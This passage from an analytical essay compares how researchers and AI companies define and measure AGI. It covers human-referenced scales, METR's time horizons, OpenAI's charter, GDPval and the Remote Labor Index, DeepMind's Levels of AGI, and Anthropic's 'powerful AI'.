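After this adjustment, AI models compared better with people in knowledge than in their other abilities. This supports Mitchell's warning that a model with a high exam score may lack the other abilities of a person with the same score.

The scale's reliability depends on how well language models can estimate people's performance. To test this, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger participants, and asked for the rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the language model, compared with 6.8 points for the unadjusted subgroup rates.

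They did much worse on TIMSS, where pupils came from many countries and the questions were more varied. The average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The unadjusted subgroup rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so they would have been better for ranking the questions by difficulty.

Even the good result on ICAR may not carry over to hard questions. An error of three percentage points barely matters for a question that half the population can solve, but if the true share is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the question drops from level 2 to level 1.4. The scale most needs to be accurate on hard questions, because they separate strong models from exceptional people. The test on ICAR was also easier than the real task, since estimating the results of all participants from some of them is a much smaller step than estimating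 the results of everyone alive from schoolchildren. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the final estimates have not been checked directly.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and they found larger errors for more culturally distant groups. They reply to the charge of circularity that people could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure feet, tables or anything else. This analogy is a good defence of using a human scale to measure humans, but it depends on someone having measured the feet. Here, an AI system estimates how well people would do, and other AI systems are then judged by that estimate.

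Using the whole world as the reference group also produces a strange "average human", because the world includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues admit that this standard may be easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults. They see the world population as a way to fix the scale's units, so that testers can then place any group on it, including 15-year-olds or surgeons. If so, testers still have to choose a reference group, but they can see how the choice affects the result.

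### Working time as a unit

METR also measures AI in human terms, using the time people take to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

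METR first pays people to attempt each task and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses a version of the task set with 228 tasks and typically about four human attempts at each. METR combines the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate.

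The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If a model has α = 6 and β = 1, with time measured in minutes, its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Its chance of success is 73% on a 32-minute task and 27% on a 128-minute task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

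The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

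METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it timed as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They are skilled but new to the project, so METR compares their times with those of a new hire or freelancer. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task in 20 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon would be a much less impressive substitute for that person.

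The exact horizon is also less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added longer tasks, but that the human times for those are also estimates.

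*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It is therefore safer to say that horizons are growing quickly than that a particular model has reached a particular number of hours.

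Time is a good unit of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is broadly true, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

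The horizon also leaves out most kinds of work. METR's main tasks come from software and related fields, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the November update, its researchers also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

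Evidence from ordinary workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that a general index of AI capabilities would predict for the same models. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The predictions were not METR's own measurements, so these ratios are a poor guide to the exact size of the gap. But METR had already found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, so a large gap between its tests and everyday work is not surprising.

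## AGI as economically valuable work

The best-known company definition of AGI uses paid work as its standard. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't explain these terms. Each has at least two reasonable readings, and a system can be AGI under one reading but not another.

### The definition phrase by phrase

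"Highly autonomous" might mean that a system can finish a task it has been given without help, or that it can also work out what needs doing. A bookkeeping program might produce perfect accounts whenever a manager gives it the right files and a clear request, but never notice on its own that a supplier has charged twice. It would be autonomous in the first sense but not the second. When Brockman and Sutskever restated the definition, they wrote "automated systems" instead, which seems to be a lower standard, since simple machines such as dishwashers are also automated.

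"Outperform humans" might refer to what a system could do or to what it does. For example, a model might prepare tax returns more accurately than accountants in every trial, but do none of the work in a country where only accountants may legally prepare them. Someone measuring how capable AI is would count this as a success, but someone measuring how many accountants have lost their jobs would not.

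Whether an AI system does "most" economically valuable work depends on how work is measured. At a dental practice, booking appointments and sending reminders might make up 80 of every 100 tasks but only 15% of the wage bill. A system that took them over would do most of the tasks but only a small share of the work as measured by wages. *Pathways to AGI* describes a related wage-based test, under which AI becomes "transformative" once it passes the test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs.

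"Economically valuable work" may or may not include physical work. If it does, AI must also control robots well to count as AGI, and that ability is improving quickly from a low level. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November. A model could therefore outperform people at most office work while robots still fail at most manual work.

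"Economically valuable work" also seems to leave out unpaid work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this treats other kinds of work as less valuable, which is a moral judgement. If value means wages, looking after a toddler is economically valuable when a nursery worker does it but not when the child's father does it at home.

### Nilsson's employment test

The charter's standard is close to one that Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which a program would pass if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His proposal, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, includes a score equal to the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

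In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) took his jobs from America's Job Bank, which he says listed more than 1,500. His sample of 22 includes paralegal, financial examiner, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Each job counts equally, whatever it pays and however many people do it. Roughly half of the 22 are desk jobs, so an AI that did office work perfectly but couldn't control a robot would score about 50%.

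Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", and his reason was that humans do all of those jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the test a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass it, but still prefers it to the Turing test. It suggests making the test more precise with an agreed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for American lorry drivers.

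The employment test differs from the charter in two ways. Nilsson required only acceptable work, so a machine could score 100% without outperforming people at any job. He also wanted one kind of system that people could teach to do any job. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes him contrasting this with automating jobs one at a time using special-purpose systems. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't mention learning, so a thousand specialised programs might together satisfy it.

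Nilsson later decided that what mattered was whether people *could* automate a job, not whether they had. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. Disappearing jobs are a more serious problem for the charter, because automation can change which work is economically valuable.

### Why the target moves

Suppose an economy pays 100 units of wages a year, and AI learns to do tasks that used to earn 60 of them. Running the AI costs little, and competition between suppliers pushes the total price of those tasks down to 2. People still earn 40 for everything else. All the work in the economy is now worth 42, and people do 95% of it by value.

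AI then takes over 60% of the remaining human work, worth 24 units, and the price of that work falls by the same factor of 30, to 0.8 units.

| Stage | Value of human work | Value of AI's work | AI's share at original prices | AI's share at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| After AI takes over work worth 60 | 40 | 2 | 60% | 5% |
| After AI takes over another 24 | 16 | 2.8 | 84% | 15% |

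AI does most of the economically valuable work after the first stage if work is measured at original prices, but at current prices it is still far from doing most of it even after the second stage. If the price of work always fell by a factor of 30 when AI took it over, AI would have to take over about 97% of the original work before it accounted for more than half of the total value at current prices.

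The true effect could be larger or smaller. *Why Are there Still So Many Jobs* argues that automation raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. If customers spent all 58 units they saved in the first stage on human work, AI's share would be 2%. If they instead bought 30 times as much of the automated work, they would still spend 60 units on it, and AI's share would stay at 60%.

A definition of AGI based on the work people are paid to do changes as that work changes. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other technology. Farm work would therefore have counted for much more in a definition written in 1900 than in one written in 2000.

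The obvious solution is to fix the list of tasks and their prices in advance. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, do this with a measure called autoflation, which is how much cheaper a fixed set of projects becomes when a buyer chooses the cheapest acceptable supplier for each, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest acceptable supplier ÷ cost with people alone)

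In the example above, the cost falls from 100 to 42 after the first stage, so autoflation is 58%. Autoflation can't fall merely because AI has made the work cheap. But a fixed list goes out of date, and a system that did all the paid work of 1900 might be of little use to an employer now.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests come closest to measuring what the charter describes. One is OpenAI's own *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it covers the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

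Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The usual headline figure is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be better or equally good. The comparisons cover a public subset of 220 tasks and take more than an hour each on average. Two human graders agree 71% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, most from the website Upwork. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

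| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, documents and spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, architecture and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result at publication, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| Best result in the latest published round, 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

The 2026 GDPval results come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September launch announcement, omits the test from its results tables. The 2026 Remote Labor Index results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

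GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard. Someone applying the charter could therefore conclude from GDPval that GPT-5.5 outperformed people at most work, but would conclude from the Remote Labor Index that it was far from doing so.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval mostly requires text and office files, which suit language models. The freelance projects often require a model to operate design software and check the result by eye. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which an evaluator had to open the file to discover. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many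 as the human evaluators.

The models' tools may explain part of the gap too. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the freelance test used Linux computers, which didn't run programs such as Photoshop, so models had to use weaker alternatives. In the first round, models also had only an hour per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their work. These better conditions may explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. However, Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 under broadly similar conditions, although it had a larger budget to cover its higher price.

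Brand and Burnham also suggest that the freelance projects are harder because they take people longer. But in the later results, models were no less successful on the projects that took people longest, whereas on METR's software tasks they were less successful on longer tasks. The difference between 7 and 29 hours therefore probably explains little of the difficulty.

The result also depends on how testers count ties. In February one version of GPT-5.2 won 50% of its GDPval comparisons and tied another 21%. If "outperform" means winning, 50% isn't most, but counting ties raises the score to 71%. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on a good professional's work. Counting ties is a sensible way to measure whether models are as good as people, but the charter requires them to be better.

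Neither score measures what percentage of the economy's work AI can do. GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, whatever its total wages, and leaves out manual work, confidential information and tasks that require talking to other people. The freelance test also excludes physical work and projects that require contact with a client. Both tests provide all the necessary information at the start, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. Brand and Burnham conclude that even if AI achieved very high scores, professionals would delegate more tasks to it and spend more time planning and checking, but would not be replaced.

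Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work come closer to a real job because the models have to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. An employee with that score would still need a good deal of supervision, so the result matters most if AGI has to be "highly autonomous".

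A different objection is that GDPval tests the wrong jobs because it chooses tasks by their share of GDP. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue this in *GDPx* because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The best model scored 12% on their own test of these fields. Their approach makes sense for predicting AI companies' revenue. But the charter refers to *most* economically valuable work, and their test can't measure how much of that AI can do because it deliberately omits government, property and insurance.

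OpenAI's economists have also checked whether better GDPval scores lead businesses to use AI more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) summarises the study, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the main figure. Across 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales, a new model's improvement on GDPval had a correlation of 0.34 with growth in the use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Improvement on the test would account for only about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, a correlation this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the two were unrelated. A model's capability is, at best, a weak guide to how much work businesses give it.

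### OpenAI's other yardsticks

OpenAI has used other measures of progress besides the charter and the $100 billion profit threshold it reportedly agreed with Microsoft. In July 2024 it showed employees a scale with five levels, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. Systems that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
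3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can help with inventions.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Goldman points out that AGI doesn't appear on this scale. Level 5 seems closest to the charter's definition, and Brockman and Sutskever had already compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company". But a system could reach Level 5 without meeting that definition. An AI that ran a whole translation agency by itself would do the work of an organisation while being useless at most other jobs. Conversely, a system might outperform individual workers in most occupations but fail to run a company because its copies coordinated badly.

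OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher, and planned to build an "automated research intern" first. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that it had reached the intern goal. The company also said that its coding agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. That figure measures how much work the agents do, but an employer would also need to know how much of it was useful.

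This goal is even further from the charter's definition of AGI than the five levels are, because AI research is one occupation and employs relatively few people. An excellent automated researcher might still be unable to do most paid work. OpenAI may care about the goal because such a researcher could speed up the development of everything else, including AGI as the charter defines it, but building the researcher would not by itself meet that definition.

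The two standards can also give different impressions of the same model. The newsletter Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released Astra, Brockman said AGI had arrived, while the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted. Interns don't usually outperform professionals, so the statements are consistent only if Astra is better than people at most other work or if Brockman was using a different definition.

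### Whether the charter measures minds or markets

The best argument for defining AGI by work is that workers and governments urgently need to know which jobs machines can do. A finance minister who relies on income tax has to plan for machines that can do most jobs, whether or not they think as people do. Knowing that a machine scored well on a set of puzzles would help her much less. The definition also doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, which is an advantage because psychologists and computer scientists can't agree on one.

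The best argument against the definition is that it depends on the economy as well as on the AI's abilities. Suppose office work earns 60% of wages in one country and 30% in another, and a model outperforms people at all office work but nothing else. The same model would be AGI in the first country but not in the second. If the definition requires AI to do the work in practice, a new licensing law or a rise in the price of electricity could also change whether the model qualifies. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this problem by distinguishing "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI" and testing only mental abilities. As a result, its score doesn't directly predict automation.

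Defenders of the charter could hold the country, the jobs and the prices fixed, and test what AI is able to do. This would remove most of the market's influence, and Nilsson's revised test already does some of this. But the finance minister would learn only which jobs machines *could* do, and she also needs to know how many people are losing them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a stricter view of economic definitions, concluding that it is unclear whether AI meets them without evidence that it has replaced workers.

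Even with everything fixed, passing the test would not show that a system was general, because a collection of specialised programs could also pass. Such a collection might be as economically important as a single machine that could learn every job. To exclude it, OpenAI would have to add Nilsson's requirement that people be able to teach the same system any job.

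## AGI as a stated level of performance

Under OpenAI's charter, a change in wages or prices can change whether a system counts as AGI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic avoid this by stating how well a system has to perform, and on how wide a range of tasks. But neither company provides a full test of whether a system meets its standard.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the scheme that Google DeepMind calls Levels of AGI. They first examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter. From these they derived six principles that they think any definition should follow:

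1. It should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it, so a machine doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. It should require both generality and performance.
3. It should cover mental tasks, including metacognitive ones (managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help), but not physical tasks.
4. It should depend on what a system is able to do, even if nobody has put it to use.
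5. Its tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even when those are hard to score automatically.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

The principle about use rules out reading the charter as requiring AI to do the work in practice. Nilsson had already concluded that AI could pass his employment test without actually doing the jobs.

Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks because most earlier definitions did so and because robots seemed to lag behind other kinds of AI. They think a robot body would make a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They admit that a system may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case robotics could be essential to some ways of building AGI. Because physical tasks are excluded, a system could reach the highest level while being unable to do about half of the jobs in Nilsson's sample.

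The scheme sorts systems by performance and scope. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
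| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
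| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The chess program Stockfish; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 of every 100 people in the reference group. From Level 2 upwards, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

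Morris and colleagues don't always keep to this rule. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw well. DALL-E 2, which drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, might not have beaten 90% of professional illustrators. They add that it may only have been Competent in practice, because many users didn't know how to prompt it well. Its level therefore depends on who uses it as well as on whom it is compared with.

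Morris and colleagues considered the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Since a system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, they classified the chatbots as Emerging AGI.

This classification makes some arguments about AGI easier to resolve, because people who disagree about whether a model is AGI may still agree about its level. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, and his account of what those models did is compatible with the scheme's label for them, Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues match most older definitions to Competent AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI. But the scheme also lets a company call a weak system AGI and leave out the word "Emerging".

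Autonomy has its own scale, from AI as a tool that a person fully controls to AI that acts alone. A system could therefore be AGI even if a person approved every step it took. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to rule this out.

The scheme still lacks a pass mark for generality. Morris and colleagues say that a system must reach a level on "most" tasks. When they discuss testing, however, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably less than 100%. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 600 of 1,000 tasks. That is most of them but not a very high share, so testers could disagree about whether the system is Competent AGI. Until researchers agree on the tasks and the pass mark, it will be easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

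### Which level DeepMind means by AGI

DeepMind's researchers have used different levels for different purposes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI, a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They focus on harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and Morris and colleagues had expected many of the most extreme risks to appear at Levels 4 and 5. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

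*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which is about what might come after AGI, uses a much lower standard. It uses "AGI" to mean a system at "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with Competent AGI, but Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult, which is a much higher standard for tasks that most people can't do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from DeepMind, recommends another reference group, a representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education. Each choice may suit its purpose, but a statement that DeepMind expects "AGI" by a certain date would mean little unless it specified the level of performance and the reference group.

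### Degrees of generality

The levels distinguish several grades of performance but have only two categories for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They propose a scale with five steps above G.0, which describes a system that can't do a task in any domain.

| Step | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
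|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that require different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None of the four they rated |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in every domain | None of the four they rated |

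AlphaGo and the Waymo car would both be narrow systems under DeepMind's scheme, though driving requires a much wider range of skills than Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators, who could govern a specialised system with rules for its own industry. A system that works in many domains may need broader rules, because a fault in one domain can spread to another.

Morris and colleagues at DeepMind do define generality as the range of tasks a system can do, which is a matter of degree, but their two categories simplify that idea. The five steps are more informative, but G.3 is very wide. If human thinking had 200 domains, G.3 would include both a system that could work in three of them and one that could work in 99. The "majority" in G.4 is also no clearer than "most" without an agreed list of domains.

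The five steps also do not specify how well a system has to perform, beyond words such as "mastery" and "successfully". A tester could add DeepMind's percentiles and describe a system as "90th percentile at G.4", which would be clearer than "Expert AGI" or "G.4" alone.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". Because the essay is about what would happen in the five to ten years after such AI arrived, he needed to define it, and he does so by listing the properties an AI model would have.

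| Property | What Amodei describes | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | An exceptional expert |
| Interfaces | Text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and more skill in using them than the most capable humans | A person working remotely, then the best people in the world |
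| Autonomy | Completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary | A smart employee |
| Physical action | Has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | None stated |
| Speed | Takes in information and acts about 10 to 100 times as fast as people | People supply the unit, but nobody works this fast |
| Copies | Millions can run at once, on separate tasks or together | None |

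Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A country of human geniuses would need decades to raise and educate its people, whereas a company can copy a trained model. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital copy can include everything the original has learned. Copies can also directly share what they learn, while a human expert has to explain it to a colleague or write it down. The human standard can't measure these abilities because people don't have them, so there is no human median to compare against.

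Speed isn't much of an obstacle, since Amodei thought the AI systems of 2024 were already fast enough. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. If that is 10 to 100 times human speed, a person would take about 3 to 33 minutes to write the page, which is plausible.

The requirement for copies is stranger, because efficient training could disqualify a model. Amodei specifies that the computers used to train the model could run millions of instances of it. If a laboratory trained an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computers, those computers might be able to run only tens of thousands of copies, so the model would not qualify.

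The best reason to include speed and the number of copies is that the effects of AI depend on them. One artificial biologist, however brilliant, would probably not transform medicine within a decade, but millions might. A definition that covered only a single copy's ability would omit much of what a government needs to plan for. Amodei's definition is therefore meaningful, even though some of its conditions describe a company's computers better than they describe a mind.

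The comparison with prize winners is harder to apply. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, and a laureate in chemistry may be a poor novelist. Amodei presumably means the best people in each field, but he doesn't say how to test whether a model is "smarter" than they are. His examples are more useful. He expects powerful AI to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and AI has since done so. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that solutions to a version of the equations with an outside force can break down in finite time. Amodei also expects powerful AI to write "extremely good novels", which critics would have to judge.

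The description of interfaces sets an even higher standard, requiring the model to be better than the most capable humans in the world at work done through a computer. DeepMind's scheme puts a system that can do this across a wide range of tasks at Level 5, artificial superintelligence. Someone who treats "powerful AI" as Anthropic's name for AGI may therefore be comparing it with far less capable systems.

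In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei keeps his definition of powerful AI but makes the accompanying image more dramatic. He repeats every property in the definition and suggests that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He then asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than *any* Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The original list required the model to be smarter than *a* prize winner in most relevant fields, and didn't mention statesmanship. A model could therefore meet the definition without being as capable as the people in the image.

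### Superintelligence as a company goal

Meta and Microsoft have named superintelligence as their goal. Fortune (2025) calls the term vague, but Genewein and colleagues give it a more definite meaning. They describe a superintelligent system as one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time.

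The comparison limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Nobody could afford to run the comparison with the experts, but it gives readers a rough idea of how capable the system would be.

Meta's descriptions of superintelligence don't state a level of performance. *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg, 2025) says the company wants to build "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone", and contrasts this with AI that replaces large parts of society. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises each person an exceptionally capable agent that understands them and their goals. These descriptions concern who controls the AI and what it is for. An assistant could be personal and understand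 its user's goals whether it was as good as an ordinary bookkeeper or better than every accountant alive. Zuckerberg also referred to early signs of AI systems improving themselves and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", as VentureBeat reports, but nobody can check how near it is without a threshold.

Microsoft's version is more detailed. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that goes "far beyond" matching people at all tasks. He heads Microsoft's superintelligence team, which the company formed after an agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research, according to Fortune (2025). He wants to build a limited kind, *humanist* superintelligence, which would always serve people, have limited autonomy and tend to specialise in particular domains.

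Suleyman's main example is a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases. He says that doctors reach about 20% at most, but also that even specialists have pass rates in the low single digits, and he doesn't reconcile the two figures. The system is impressive on either comparison, but DeepMind's scheme would class it as narrow, and Genewein and colleagues exclude narrow systems from superintelligence. "Humanist superintelligence" therefore mostly describes how AI should behave and how much people should control it, which are important requirements that a weak system could meet as easily as a strong one.

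### A system that forgets last week's work

These definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to the same system. Suppose an AI system beats 95% of specialists in most fields but can't learn from last week's work. A law firm corrects a mistake in how the system drafts leases. The system follows the correction for the rest of the conversation but repeats the mistake a week later.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
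|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Expert AGI, if brief learning counts | 95 is between the 90th and 99th percentiles |
| Shah and colleagues' threshold | Not reached | They require the 99th percentile |
| Genewein and colleagues' "AGI" | AGI | It far exceeds the median human in most fields |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's steps | G.4 | It covers the majority of domains but not every task |
| Powerful AI | Not reached | It falls short of the best people in each field |
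| Personal superintelligence | No verdict | Meta states no level of performance |
| Humanist superintelligence | No verdict | Microsoft states no level, and the system isn't specialised |

DeepMind's levels don't settle whether the system is general, because a general system must be able to learn new skills and Morris and colleagues don't say how long it must retain them. They require this ability because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Developers couldn't have prepared this one for the firm's way of drafting leases, which suggests that it should fail. But ChatGPT didn't learn from one conversation to the next in 2023 either, and Morris and colleagues still classified it as general. The only other category is narrow, which is an odd description of a system that outperforms most specialists in most fields.

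Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can record a system's poor memory without changing its generality rating, because they rate the complexity of an agent's goals separately. They note that poor memory severely limits an agent's ability to pursue long-term goals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists learning and memory as separate faculties among its ten mental faculties.

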